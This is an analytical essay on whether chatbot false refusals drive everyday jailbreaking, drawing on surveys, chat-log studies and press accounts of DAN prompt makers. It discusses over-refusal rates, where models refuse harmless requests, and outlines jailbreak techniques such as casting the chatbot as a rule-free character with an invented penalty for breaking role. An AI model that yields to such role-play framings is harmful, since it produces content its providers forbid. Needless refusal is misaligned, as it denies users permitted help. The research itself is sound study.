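# Frustration with refusals as a motive for everyday jailbreaking

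## Everyday jailbreaking and the claim that refusals cause it

Jailbreaking a chatbot means trying, through wording alone, to make it produce something it refuses to produce. The word comes from mobile phones. Early iPhone owners jailbroke their devices to install pirated software or just to change the background image, as Inie, Stray and Derczynski recall in *Summon a demon and bind it* (2025). OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people were soon posting screenshots of jailbreaks on Twitter and Reddit. Some wrote jailbreak prompts, which are reusable texts that other users copy, adapt and share. The best-known family, DAN (short for "Do Anything Now"), dates from December 2022.

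Users who jailbreak chatbots often say they did it because the chatbot refused a harmless request. If that is the main cause, companies could reduce jailbreaking by making their chatbots refuse less. But people also jailbreak for fun, out of curiosity, for attention online, or to get material that chatbots should withhold, and it isn't clear that fewer refusals would stop them. Estimating how much each motive matters requires careful definitions, because researchers use the same terms for different things.

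### False and justified refusals

After its main training, a language model will continue almost any text, including instructions for a crime, so companies train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and the training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer. If they prefer a polite no to a bomb recipe, the model learns to decline. Many companies also add separate filters that block user messages or chatbot answers in forbidden categories. A refusal is either a reply that declines a request or a block by a filter, on grounds of policy or safety.

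Because the model and the filter can't check a person's intent, they have to judge a request by its text, and harmless text can look a lot like dangerous text. If someone asks how to kill a frozen program on a laptop and gets a warning about violence, that is a false refusal, because the provider's rules allow the request and an answer would hurt nobody. Refusing to write an email that poses as a bank to collect passwords is justified, since the provider's rules forbid the request.

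Whether a request does harm is a separate question from whether the provider's rules allow it, though. Erotica for an adult reader may harm no one and still break the rules, so the user will call the refusal false and the provider will call it justified. Violent fiction raises the same problem. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) describes a respondent to a British survey who got stuck on a gory scene while writing a book with a chatbot's help.

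Cases like these may make up a large part of what people complain about. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, studied 275,635 requests for stories in WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users got free access to ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. The models refused about 23% of the explicit requests, a label that took in sexual, fetish and body-humour content, and 1.9% of the rest. Explicit requests made up 43.5% of the collection, so if those rates hold throughout, roughly nine refusals in ten fell on explicit material. Outright blunders over innocent stories were comparatively rare. (WildChat may have attracted people who wanted to try disallowed prompts out of sight, so the proportions need not hold for chatbot users in general.)

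Some requests are hard to classify because whether they are harmful depends on who is asking. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) gives the example of a person who asks for a list of common gaslighting tactics to check whether someone is manipulating them; a manipulator could send the same words. In a survey for that paper, with 95 valid responses, 66.3% of respondents said that a chatbot had refused a request they considered legitimate. Because respondents judged their own requests, this figure does not measure how often chatbots refuse requests wrongly, as the paper points out.

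How a model refuses can annoy people, as can the refusal itself. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared refusals from different models and classed 70% of the reasons they gave as ethical and only 6% as appeals to policy. It found that refusals typically contained a negative judgement of the request and did little to soften it. Several older models, including GPT-4o, mostly declined without giving a reason. That is not obviously kinder, since flat refusals drew the most negative reactions in the experiments of *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), while partial answers drew the mildest.

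### What counts as a jailbreak

Everyday jailbreaking is jailbreaking by ordinary users for their own purposes. It differs from red teaming, in which people try to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses, often as paid work, and from organised crime, in which people use jailbreaks for fraud or malware. A bored student, a security tester and a fraudster can all use the same prompt, so its text may not show who is using it or why.

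Even the people involved disagree on what to call the activity. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 of the most active early experimenters, from research scientists to someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm, and asked what they called it. Six said "prompt engineering", four "red teaming" and two "jailbreaking". The researchers called all of it red teaming, although most of the interviewees did it in their own time and mainly because they enjoyed it. A reader who relied on the paper's title would mistake much everyday jailbreaking for security work.

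Rephrasing is harder to distinguish from jailbreaking. A person who responds to a refusal by truthfully adding that the question is about their own medication is trying to get an answer through wording alone, and on a literal reading that would be a jailbreak. It is more sensible to distinguish the two by the purpose of the new wording. A clarification gives the chatbot better information for applying its rules, whereas a jailbreak tries to stop the rules from applying, for instance by having the chatbot play a character who has none. Sending the same message again is neither. Deshmukh and colleagues found that users did this after 17% of refusals of sensitive prompts, compared with 8% after other replies, and that for the average user the repeat got past the refusal about 36% of the time.

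Researchers define jailbreaking differently, so their estimates of how common it is also differ. Grosse and Ebert, who surveyed UK adults in mid-2024, report that 28% of regular chatbot users had jailbroken. They define jailbreaking broadly as any attempt to overcome a system's built-in limitations, and they asked whether people had ever tried to get an output that the chatbot had at first intentionally refused. Someone could answer yes after pasting in the DAN jailbreak prompt or after explaining that the gore was for a novel. Grosse and Ebert put the question only to people who had already reported a refusal, so the figure excludes anyone who opened with a jailbreak prompt and was never refused.

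*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a much narrower count, based on 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets. It defines a jailbreak prompt as one intentionally designed to get past a model's safeguards and draw out harmful content that breaks the vendor's policy. In practice, the researchers relied largely on labels that users of those platforms had attached, and identified 1,405 jailbreak prompts (9.3%). Of the 7,308 accounts that shared prompts, 803 (11%) had shared at least one jailbreak prompt. That 11% is not comparable with the 28%, because it is a share of people who publish prompts rather than of people who use chatbots every week. Somebody who copies a jailbreak prompt from Reddit without ever posting one is counted only in the 28%.

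Studies that use chat logs also have to decide what counts as a refusal. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), which covers conversations about programming, looks for cases where the model refuses and later complies. It calls these "refusal circumvention", a wider category than jailbreaking. Some of these refusals have nothing to do with safety. The model may have refused because the specification was incomplete or the task was too large, and a programmer who then splits the job into smaller pieces hasn't bypassed any restriction that a company cares about. Counts of refusals can also include replies where the model is simply unable to do what the user wants. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), 138 of 450 labelled conversations (30.7%) contained a reply along the lines of "I cannot", most often where the user wanted something other than text. Such replies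 can be just as irritating as a policy refusal, but loosening the rules would not remove them.

### Three claims about cause

The idea that refusals cause everyday jailbreaking combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that a false refusal leads a person to try a jailbreak, that shared annoyance sustains the communities where people exchange jailbreak prompts, and that fewer false refusals would reduce the demand for jailbreaks.

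To show that a false refusal led someone to jailbreak, a researcher has to show that the refusal came first, that it was false, and that the person wasn't about to try a jailbreak anyway. Chat logs can help establish the order of events. Deshmukh and colleagues grouped similar story prompts into chains of successive edits and found that the first jailbreak prompt was at the very start of the chain in 83.1% of cases. They take this as a sign that jailbreaking is usually an up-front strategy and not a reaction to refusal. The finding counts against the simple account in which a user asks plainly, is refused and then tries a jailbreak. It doesn't rule out that refusals cause jailbreaking, because a chain joins only prompts that resemble one another. A writer who met refusals over one story in March may well open the next one in April with a jailbreak, and no refusal would appear before it in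 that chain. Finding out what the same person would have done without the refusal requires an experiment that randomly assigns who is refused.

Testing the claim about communities requires evidence about what members post, whether complaints about refusals lead to exchanges of prompts, and whether interest fades when the complaints do. Shen and colleagues note that r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a section of Reddit devoted to the practice, drew 12,800 members in six months, but people could have joined for almost any reason. Some may have joined after a single frustrating refusal and stayed for the company, and others because they enjoy breaking things. A few hobbyists with no grievance may also write most of the prompts, while a much larger number of frustrated people use them. Frustration would then be a major motive for using jailbreak prompts but hardly a motive for writing them.

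Demand here means how many users try to jailbreak a chatbot and how often, whether or not they succeed. Attempts may rise even as a company hardens its model and successful jailbreaks become rare. Testing whether refusals cause demand therefore requires changing how much a chatbot refuses and then counting attempts. Even a fall in attempts could mean either that people got what they wanted or that they moved to another chatbot.

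Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a version of this claim in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Sam Altman* (2023), an interview released on 25 March. Fridman asked how OpenAI could keep people from jailbreaking GPT. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman answered that OpenAI wanted users to have a lot of control within broad bounds, and that "the whole reason for jailbreaking" was that it had not yet figured out how to give them that. He thought that the more OpenAI solved this problem, the "less need" there would be for jailbreaking. Fridman compared this to piracy and Spotify, presumably meaning that people pirate less music once a convenient legal service exists. Altman added that people no longer jailbroke iPhones much, partly because it had become harder and partly because an ordinary iPhone could do much more than before.

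Altman was talking about control, which is broader than false refusals. A company could correct every false refusal and still leave users unable to set the chatbot's tone, have it argue a political view or write erotica. His iPhone example also includes two explanations for the decline of phone jailbreaking, and the decline alone isn't enough to distinguish between them. He gave grounds for doubting his claim about "the whole reason" in the same conversation. He recalled working on a jailbreak of the first iPhone when he was young and thinking it was "so cool", which sounds more like a pastime than a complaint, and he said that people really want to push on the edges of these systems. His prediction that there would be less need for jailbreaking is more modest, and is the part worth testing. Altman clearly saw some merit in the complaint about refusals, since he called OpenAI's refusals at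 the time "early and imperfect" and said he disliked the feeling of being "scolded by a computer".

### Rival motives

Curiosity is the most obvious alternative to frustration, since people want to know what a new machine can do and where its limits are. For others, jailbreaking is a game against the safeguards. People who post their results may also want status, and many of the experimenters whom Inie and colleagues interviewed mentioned the social credit they could get by adding something good to the discussion. Some also had a professional interest or worried about what would happen if nobody tested these systems in the open, motives that are closer to red teaming. Other people want content that they know is forbidden. Finally, a person may believe that a company has no business deciding what an adult may read or write, and might jailbreak a chatbot on that principle even if it had never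 refused them anything. Altman acknowledged the force of this objection when he said that talk of aligning AI with human values carries a hidden asterisk, meaning the values that the speaker approves of.

A more permissive chatbot would affect these motives differently. A novelist who only wanted the gory scene would no longer need a jailbreak if the chatbot wrote it. A person who enjoys the contest would need a new target, and fewer refusals may just make the remaining ones more of a challenge.

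A person can have several motives at once. Grosse and Ebert offered respondents three (entertainment, exploring the chatbot's capabilities and boundaries, and seeking specific information), and 65 people picked two and 38 picked all three. Frustration was not an option, and the closest choice for a frustrated user was perhaps seeking specific information. But that option fits someone who wants a forged prescription as well as it fits the novelist, and both may sincerely feel that the chatbot is too strict. One respondent added in a free-text answer that the chatbot had misread the request and that they were "doing nothing wrong". Someone who had met a false refusal would write the same thing, but the survey does not record what the request was.

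## What jailbreak makers said about their reasons

In early 2023, several people who had written well-known jailbreak prompts explained their reasons to reporters. Inie and colleagues had just finished interviewing a larger group of early experimenters. Curiosity and fun come up in these accounts far more often than frustration. Many of the makers thought ChatGPT was too strict, but that doesn't mean they started jailbreaking because of it.

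### DAN and its successors

Walker, a 22-year-old college student, posted the first DAN prompt on Reddit in December 2022. He gave reporters only his first name to avoid online harassment. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023), he began testing ChatGPT's limits almost as soon as a friend told him about it. Users of a Reddit forum were sharing ways to make the chatbot imitate a computer terminal, or talk about Israel and the Palestinians like a teenage "mean girl." They inspired Walker to write a prompt that cast ChatGPT as a character with no rules to follow.

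His post rose to the top of the forum, and other users tried the prompt and posted the results. As DAN, the chatbot blamed the CIA for the assassination of John F. Kennedy and gave an exact date and time for the singularity, the point at which AI becomes too smart for humans to control. It also explained how to pull out someone's teeth as painfully as possible. Few people outside the forum paid attention because ChatGPT had not yet reached the mainstream.

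Within days, some users found that ChatGPT had started refusing certain questions even as DAN, including questions about covid-19. Walker and others suspected that OpenAI was closing the gaps he had found. OpenAI declined to comment on DAN, but Mira Murati, its chief technology officer at the time, had told the newspaper in December that the company was updating the model every week. Users reworded the prompt until it worked again and published the new versions as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on.

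DAN became famous with version 5.0, which a Reddit user called SessionGloomy posted on 4 February 2023. It turned the role play into a game with a penalty for stepping out of character. The penalty was made up, but the prompt worked and went viral. By 7 February, according to Vice, users had already posted DAN 6.0 and a version called SAM, for "Simple DAN", and OpenAI appeared to have added more filters.

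Frustration could explain this cycle, since each fix took away something users had enjoyed, and some surely resented that. But each fix also created a new puzzle, and whoever solved it could give their jailbreak the next version number.

### What the makers told reporters

Walker gave different reporters slightly different reasons. He told The Washington Post that anyone who sees a machine generate all types of content will want to know what its limit is. He wanted to find out whether he could get around the restrictions and "show they aren't necessarily that strict". Getahun (2023) reports in *Breaking ChatGPT* that Walker got the idea while scrolling through posts by people building deliberately "evil" versions of the chatbot. He wanted a neutral version that would ignore its preset restrictions, and he spent about an hour and a half testing the prompt. He also said that some people had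 found the restrictions were "limiting content that probably shouldn't have been restricted".

That complaint is about false refusals other people had run into, and neither article mentions ChatGPT refusing a harmless request from Walker himself. He also began testing its limits so early that he can't have had much time to get frustrated. False refusals may have helped persuade him that the prompt was worth sharing, but they don't seem to be why he started testing.

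David Blunk, who wrote DAN 3.0, told Getahun that there was a "fun side" to getting ChatGPT to break its rules, especially for people who work in cyber security and are used to breaking things. He fully agreed that OpenAI should take responsibility for its model, but thought that it had made ChatGPT "too restrictive". The other DAN makers in Getahun's article also all criticised the filters, but generally agreed that some should exist. Their objection, like Blunk's, was to how strict the filters were. If OpenAI had loosened the filters as much as Blunk wanted, he would have had no complaint left, but he could still have enjoyed trying to get around them.

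SessionGloomy told Getahun that writing DAN 5.0 was "just a fun task" to see whether they could get past the filters and how popular their post would be compared with those of other DAN makers. Neither stated reason concerned what the filters blocked. They were also working on a new jailbreak so "extreme" that they might never release it, which would be of little use to someone who only wanted answers to harmless questions.

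Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, ran Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors could submit jailbreak prompts, try other people's and vote on how well they worked. He also had a newsletter about prompts with several thousand followers. Metz (2023) reports in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* that Albert saw a refusal as a puzzle. He said getting past one was "kind of like a video game" and compared it to unlocking the next level.

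Albert had used jailbreaks to get directions for building weapons and a plan for turning all humans into paperclips, a stock example of AI disaster. He had also used them to get imitations of Ernest Hemingway. ChatGPT writes those without a jailbreak, but Albert thought the jailbroken ones came closer to Hemingway's concise style. He wanted better writing and had no refusal to get around. Vice likewise noted that jailbreaks gave users a funnier and more personal ChatGPT. Correcting false refusals would not remove style as a reason to jailbreak.

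The Reddit user who wrote DAN 6.0 told Vice that he had "lots of reasons", beginning with his dislike of the "sociopolitical biases" he believed OpenAI had built into ChatGPT. He wanted to make those biases easier to see, help programmers by exposing the model's failures, and remind everyone that there is always a way around "freedom restricting rules". Vice disputed that the model was biased and attributed what he had noticed to moderation that keeps it from promoting hateful speech and conspiracy theories.

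DAN 6.0's creator and Vice disagreed about which refusals were false. OpenAI's content policy prohibited hateful output, so a refusal to produce it was justified, however political it looked to the user. DAN 6.0's creator sounds frustrated, but OpenAI could have corrected every false refusal without satisfying him, because he objected to the rules themselves.

The person who best fits the simple story, in which a false refusal leads to a jailbreak, was a professor. Mark Riedl, who studies human-centred AI at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted ChatGPT to predict the winner of the American college basketball tournament. "It just didn't want to tell me," he told Metz. He used a jailbreak prompt and eventually coaxed it into picking Gonzaga University, which did not win. A basketball forecast harms nobody, and the refusal came before the jailbreak. Even so, Riedl had a professional interest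 in how chatbots fail. Metz points out that his question could have exposed bias in the model, and he had also planted a false detail about himself online to see whether Bing's chatbot would repeat it. (It did.)

Jenna Burrell, director of research at the non-profit group Data & Society, told Metz that she mostly saw "playful hacker behavior". She compared people like Albert to the phone phreaks, hobbyists who from the 1950s on worked out how to manipulate the telephone network. She also thought that jailbreak prompts could give people a sense of control over a new technology. Sam Altman similarly blamed jailbreaking on users' lack of control, but he was wrong to call it "the whole reason", since SessionGloomy wanted to outdo the other DAN makers.

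### The interviews by Inie, Stray and Derczynski

A newspaper article has room for only a sentence or two from each maker, but a study by Inie's team let people talk at length. In PsyPost's *LLM red teamers*, Inie explained that people worldwide were sharing screenshots of chatbot failures, publicly and in closed Discord channels, and that her team wanted to find out what drove this "communal limit-testing".

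Inie and colleagues held their interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, before DAN 5.0 appeared. They first approached the people most active in online discussions and demonstrations of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. They stopped at 28 because further interviews were adding little to their categories. Of the 28 participants, 24 identified themselves as men. The researchers had approached twelve practitioners who were not men, but only four agreed to an interview. Eight participants had doctorates, while some had no education beyond high school. The group's employers included Microsoft, Google and Scale AI. One participant estimated that "at most like a dozen people on Twitter" were active in the jailbreaking community.

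The researchers used grounded theory, which means they built an explanation from the interviews rather than testing an existing hypothesis. They told participants the aims of the study only at the end, and asked them to share their screens and demonstrate an attack. The recordings came to 1,603 minutes, or nearly an hour per person. The researchers then coded the transcripts by attaching short labels to passages. Two of them coded three interviews together, then invited one of the three interviewees to join them as a third coder because they valued his knowledge. The three divided up ten more interviews and coded two more together, and Inie coded the last 13 alone.

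This produced 265 labels on more than 2,000 passages. The team sorted the labels into 16 categories and a leftover group, then used the categories to work out what the activity was and why people did it. Having an interviewee among the coders gave the team inside knowledge but also gave the community some say in how the study described it.

Inie and colleagues concluded that the activity has five defining characteristics:

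- It is limit-seeking. Participants most often talked about the model as a fortress, with walls to get around and guards to bypass.
- It is non-malicious. Participants said they had no interest in doing harm or breaking the law.
- It is manual. People write the prompts themselves, in ordinary language, and do not have software generate them.
- It is a team effort. Participants borrowed ideas from one another and were careful to give credit.
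- It takes an "alchemist mindset". People mix things together without knowing why a mixture works, and one participant enjoyed calling prompts spells and the models demons.

The second characteristic is the hardest to verify. In a 2023 preprint of the study, Inie and colleagues wrote that none of the participants had seemed interested in crime during long, frank private conversations. In the published version, they attribute this claim to the participants and acknowledge that people were unlikely to disclose illegal activity to them. Participants may also have withheld motives that were merely embarrassing.

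They distinguish a goal, which lies in the future, from a motivation, which they define as an accumulation of past experiences that drives a person towards a goal. The motivations they report are curiosity, fun, concern about harm, and professional and social rewards. Frustration with refusals is not among them, although a string of annoying refusals would fit their definition well. Most participants did it for fun. One asked, "Does it need a purpose?" Another described wondering whether the model would do something, then getting trapped in trial and error for an hour or two. Apart from the professional red teamers, most participants spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, which is a long time to spend at the upper end if they only wanted an answer that a search engine could probably give them.

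The concerned participants had a different complaint about OpenAI. One wanted to show that Altman was wrong to believe he had his models under control, and that they would "break down immediately" against a clever opponent. He jailbroke ChatGPT because he thought its restrictions were too weak, so fewer refusals would probably not have reassured him.

Some participants hoped that the work would lead to a job. Some valued the social credit, and one of them recalled a tweet, seen by about 100,000 people, in which ChatGPT rewrote a rap song in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*. The researchers asked explicitly about such outside rewards, so participants may have mentioned them more readily than they would have unprompted.

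Participants also described games in which the player has to get the model to say a particular forbidden thing, such as ideas for crimes, a recommendation of cannibalism or instructions for raising the dead. One participant set these challenges for friends and family. Players presumably picked such targets because the model would refuse them, and hardly any players needed the answer. The refusal is part of the game, and the player doesn't care whether it is justified.

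### What the interviews contain about frustration

The full list of labels includes "frustration", "censorship", "unwanted safety" and "goal: getting around block". Inie and colleagues quote nobody under any of these labels, so the published findings show that the coders applied them to some passages, but not what participants said in those passages.

The labels' positions in the list give a few hints. The researchers filed "goal: getting around block" under motivation, near labels for challenge, curiosity and limit-testing, so it doesn't necessarily mean the block annoyed anyone. They put "frustration" among personal reactions, next to surprise. A participant might have been frustrated by a false refusal, or by a prompt that stopped working overnight, which happened often at the time. The researchers put "censorship" and "unwanted safety" in the leftover group, with labels such as "toys"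 and "sword". "Unwanted safety" sounds like a complaint about false refusals, but a two-word label can't show how strongly anyone felt or whether that feeling led them to jailbreak.

The researchers mostly avoided counting participants because they doubted that anyone can meaningfully count how many people felt something or how strongly. They used "most" for more than 14 people, "many" for 7 to 13, "some" for 4 to 6 and "few" for two or three. They also left out many of the participants' observations for lack of space, so the study can't establish that frustration was absent. Still, they set out to explain why people made jailbreaks, and if frustration had been a leading motive for many of the 28 participants, it would be odd to leave it out of the section on motivations.

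A few of the published quotations come close to describing frustration with refusals. One participant wanted a fight scene between Tom Bombadil, a character from Tolkien, and Drax, a character from Marvel's films. The model apparently refused, since he then asked for a story in which the two sit in the woods and discuss their inner feelings. He called the result "absolutely hilarious" and more entertaining than the fight would have been. If the model did refuse the fight scene, most people would consider that a false refusal, and he responded by asking for something else and enjoying it.

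Others disagreed with the rules. Several participants doubted that offensive language, which had drawn the most press attention, was the most harmful thing a model could produce. One said that rude output was no big deal if only the user saw it, but that a bot insulting other people on social media did real harm. Another, the participant who wanted to prove that Altman lacked control, did not think people cared whether an AI said racist things. He seems to have thought some of the restrictions pointless but still worried that OpenAI couldn't enforce them.

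Some participants were also irritated by bland answers. Inie and colleagues observe that developers close the gaps when people share jailbreaks openly, and that this may produce more of what one participant called "anodyne waffly answers". Another spoke of an incurable "LinkedIn brain condition". If they are right, jailbreaks also cause some of the frustration, because they lead companies to tighten their models, which annoys users. Some of those users may then look for a jailbreak. Frustration would then still matter, but mostly for people who arrived after the first enthusiasts.

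Finally, hobbyists often judged an attempt by whether they got the model to obey, while professional red teamers looked for ways it failed. Wanting a machine to obey differs from being angry that it refused. But hobbyists' focus on obedience gives some support to Altman's broader point about control, perhaps more than to the narrower claim about false refusals.

### How far to trust the reasons

All of these people explained their reasons after the fact, so makers who mention strictness may overstate how much it motivated them at the start. Someone who jailbroke ChatGPT out of boredom in December could sincerely say in February that they did it because ChatGPT was too restrictive, having since read dozens of similar complaints. Some may also have used the complaint as an excuse, because resisting censorship sounds more respectable than playing with something forbidden.

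It is just as possible that the makers' stated reasons understate their frustration with refusals. Curiosity and fun are safer to admit to a reporter than wanting pornography. The study of story requests by Deshmukh and colleagues suggests that most of the refused requests probably involved explicit material, yet none of the makers whom the reporters quoted mentioned wanting any. Perhaps none of them did, but a person whose real motive was a refused sex scene had good reason to talk about puzzles and video games instead.

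Makers had a further reason to present themselves as testers. OpenAI welcomed people who exposed its models' failures, but a maker who admitted to wanting forbidden content risked losing an account. A spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models, but that it would warn or suspend users who kept prompting for content that broke its policies, and might ban them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shared one of Albert's posts and wrote that the company was considering a programme to pay people for finding weak spots.

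The makers' actions fit curiosity and competition better than a need for particular answers. Walker started testing at once, SessionGloomy was working on a jailbreak too extreme to publish, and Albert collected other people's prompts as well as writing his own. If false refusals had driven them, they would probably have remembered the request that ChatGPT refused, as Riedl did, and might have lost interest once they had their answer.

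The choice of interviewees may exaggerate how important fun is to users generally. Inie and colleagues sought out the most active people, and people who spend many evenings on a pastime usually enjoy it. They also counted sharing outputs with peers as part of red teaming, so the study excluded anyone who used a jailbreak once, in private. A novelist who pastes in DAN to get one scene written has no reason to join a Discord channel or talk to a journalist. Most participants were also men. The researchers suggest this may be because much of the activity is tinkering, which earlier studies found interests women less. Frustration with refusals presumably doesn't depend on a taste for tinkering, so it may be more evenly spread among users than the urge to write jailbreak prompts.

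The accounts are also old. They date from the first five months after ChatGPT's release, when every limit was new, and Inie and colleagues call their findings a snapshot. In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, from 2026, Ryan Aliapoulios, a researcher at the threat-intelligence group Open Measures, describes jailbreaking as a former "niche community interest" that has become an ecosystem across several platforms, each with its own role. His research is about cybercrime, so it reveals little about the novelist or the bored student, but people who sell jailbreaks have a financial motive, which Walker and Blunk never mentioned.

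Several of the DAN makers predicted that the argument over restrictions would soon become obsolete because anyone who disliked ChatGPT's filters would switch to open-source models, which Blunk thought would have no filters. Developers have since released many capable open models, but according to Aliapoulios, jailbreaking has grown anyway. Criminals may account for much of that growth, and many ordinary users would rather keep the chatbot they know than set up another.

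Even an honest maker can speak only for himself, and a jailbreak prompt's success depends on its readers. SessionGloomy wrote DAN 5.0 for fun and wanted the post to be popular. If readers upvoted it because they were tired of refusals, they rewarded SessionGloomy and encouraged the next maker to write DAN 6.0. They may also have upvoted it because the answers made them laugh.

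## What a survey of ordinary users found

A survey of the general public can reach private users whom interviews with jailbreak makers leave out. Grosse and Ebert ran one in Britain in June and July 2024. They were mainly interested in security and privacy, and most of their questions were about the files people upload to chatbots, the programs they connect and the personal data they type in. Only four were about refusals and jailbreaking. The answers suggest that more than a quarter of regular users had tried to get something a chatbot had refused them, and that about half of those people wanted the information itself.

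### How the survey worked

Grosse and Ebert recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They first asked 3,270 UK adults how often they used chatbots. The sample matched the adult population by age, gender and ethnicity, except that it had too few Asian people over 55. In this sample, 1,166 people (35.7%) used a chatbot such as ChatGPT at least once a week, and 1,043 of those completed the main questionnaire, which paid 75 pence for about five minutes. Grosse and Ebert discarded 137 of them for failing a quality check, saying they didn't use chatbots after all, or finishing implausibly fast. That left 906 people, 840 of whom used ChatGPT, so the results are mostly about ChatGPT as it was in mid-2024.

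Three volunteers tried an early draft of the survey while thinking aloud, and found all four questions about jailbreaking unclear. Grosse and Ebert rewrote them, and four new testers had only minor comments. The draft listed two possible motives, and the first volunteers pointed out that the wish to test boundaries was missing. Grosse and Ebert added it, and it became the most popular answer in the survey, but nobody seems to have suggested adding frustration.

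### How many people tried

The questions avoided the word "jailbreak", since people can jailbreak a chatbot without calling it that. Grosse and Ebert first asked whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused an answer or a task, for example by saying it was not allowed to answer. They asked everyone who said yes how they had noticed, and whether they had ever tried to make the chatbot produce something it "intentionally refused to at first". Those who had tried then gave their motives.

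| Question | Never | Once | Several times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a chatbot ever intentionally refused you? | 483 | 186 | 165 |
| Have you tried to get the refused output anyway? | 107 | 114 | 117 |

The first row adds up to 834 people. Of these, 351 (42%) had met at least one refusal, and 231 of the 351 had tried to get the output anyway. That is about two thirds of those who had met a refusal, and about 28% of the 834. The paper also gives the second share as 27% and as "a fourth". Dividing 231 by all 906 participants gives about a fourth. Grosse and Ebert do not explain why 72 participants are missing from the first question. Another 13 people who had met a refusal are missing from the second row, perhaps because they were unsure.

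If the respondents resemble other weekly users, roughly one UK adult in ten was a weekly user who had tried to get round a refusal, which makes doing so fairly ordinary. The figure gives little indication of how often people tried, partly because the questionnaire's only positive answers were "once" and "frequently". The paper reports "frequently" as "several times", but neither answer on the questionnaire was accurate for someone who had tried twice in a year.

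Two thirds is a high proportion, but it is weaker evidence that refusals lead to jailbreaking than it first appears, because the survey put the second question only to people who had met a refusal. The other 483 had no chance to report a jailbreak, so every jailbreaker in the survey had necessarily met a refusal.

A comparison within the 351 people who had met a refusal would have been more informative. If refusals push people into jailbreaking, those who had met several should have been more likely to try it than those who had met one. Grosse and Ebert collected the answers needed to check this but do not report the comparison. Even a clear difference could have another explanation, because people who enjoy testing a chatbot will run into more refusals than people who use it to draft emails. The 107 who never tried are easier to interpret. Nearly a third of the people who had met a refusal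 did not try to get around it with that chatbot, though the survey did not ask whether they gave up, used a search engine or went to a competitor.

In the sample, 32% of men (168) and 16% of women (60) had tried jailbreaking. People who rated themselves as more skilled with chatbots had also tried it more often, as had both the newest and the longest-standing users. But when Grosse and Ebert tested such characteristics together in a regression, none of them predicted who would jailbreak.

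The paper does not break down refusals by gender, so it is possible that men asked for more things that chatbots refuse. Lack of skill probably did not hold women back. Inie and colleagues cite a 92-participant study by Yu and colleagues in which people with no special training could jailbreak models effectively.

### The reasons they gave

Of the 231 respondents who had tried jailbreaking, 129 said they wanted to explore the chatbot's capabilities or boundaries, 121 did it for fun or entertainment, and 120 wanted to obtain information. They could choose more than one reason, and a little over half chose each of these. Fun was the leading motive among the enthusiasts whom Inie and colleagues interviewed, but in this survey it was about as common as wanting information.

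The paper's account of how these reasons overlapped contains a mistake. Grosse and Ebert write that 65 people chose two reasons, 38 chose all three and 191 chose only one, which would make 294 people. The totals give a different answer. The three reasons received 370 ticks altogether. The people who chose two reasons account for 130 of those and the people who chose three account for 114, which leaves 126 people with a single reason. With two more who wrote in a reason of their own, this comes to exactly 231. (The figure of 191 matches the number who chose either one reason or two, which is probably how the mistake arose.)

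The corrected totals give a range for how many people fit the simple story, in which a user wants an answer, meets a refusal and jailbreaks the chatbot to get it. Of the 231, 109 chose fun, exploration or both but not information, so by their own account they did not do it to get the answer. Of the 120 who chose information, between 17 and 82 chose nothing else, depending on how many of the 65 pairs included it. People who wanted only the information therefore made up between 7% and 35% of those who tried.

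Women chose entertainment least often (21 of the 60), while men chose information least often (85 of the 168). The differences were not statistically significant, and with only 60 women they could easily be due to chance, though they would fit the suggestion that women are less interested in tinkering.

### Where frustration could be hiding

The survey's answer categories don't separate frustrated users from people who were playing. Some of the 120 information seekers presumably wanted forbidden material, and a person annoyed by a refusal could have chosen any of several answers. They might tick "information" because they still wanted the answer, or "explore boundaries" because they wondered whether the chatbot would really keep refusing something so trivial. Somebody who wanted a racy story for their own amusement would probably have ticked "entertainment", even if a refusal had made them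 furious, because "information" is an odd description of a poem, a picture or a love scene.

Frustration with false refusals is most apparent in the two reasons that people wrote in themselves, about the gory scene in a book and the misread request. The first is ambiguous. The respondent complained that "unfortunately, it would describe a gory scene". "It" could mean the book, or the respondent may have left out a "not", but presumably the chatbot objected to the gore. The second was clearly a false refusal, by the respondent's account.

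Neither person mentioned being annoyed, though both evidently thought the chatbot had got in their way for no good reason. It is also unclear whether either of them jailbroke anything in the narrower sense. The second person may have just explained what they meant.

Two people out of 231 is less than 1%, but that does not show that frustration is rare, because people filling in a five-minute questionnaire for 75 pence usually tick a printed answer if one roughly fits. If Grosse and Ebert had kept their original two motives, most people who wanted to explore boundaries would probably have ticked "fun" or "information", and only a handful would have written in their own answer.

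Grosse and Ebert suggest that people who jailbreak for information may be running into deliberate limits or poor performance, or may be frustrated because the chatbot is hard to use, and they call for research to find out which. They also wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would be a better name than jailbreaking for most of what they found. That name suits the 129 people who wanted to explore, but is less apt for the writer with the gory scene, who was trying to finish a book.

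### What counted as a refusal

The survey did not record what people had asked for, so nobody could judge whether the refusals were false. Some may not have been policy or safety refusals. When Grosse and Ebert asked people how they had noticed the refusal, 199 said the chatbot had shown its policy or terms of use, which points fairly clearly to a policy refusal. Another 159 said it kept failing to provide what they wanted, 47 had seen an error, and 25 wrote that it had told them it couldn't do the task or give the answer.

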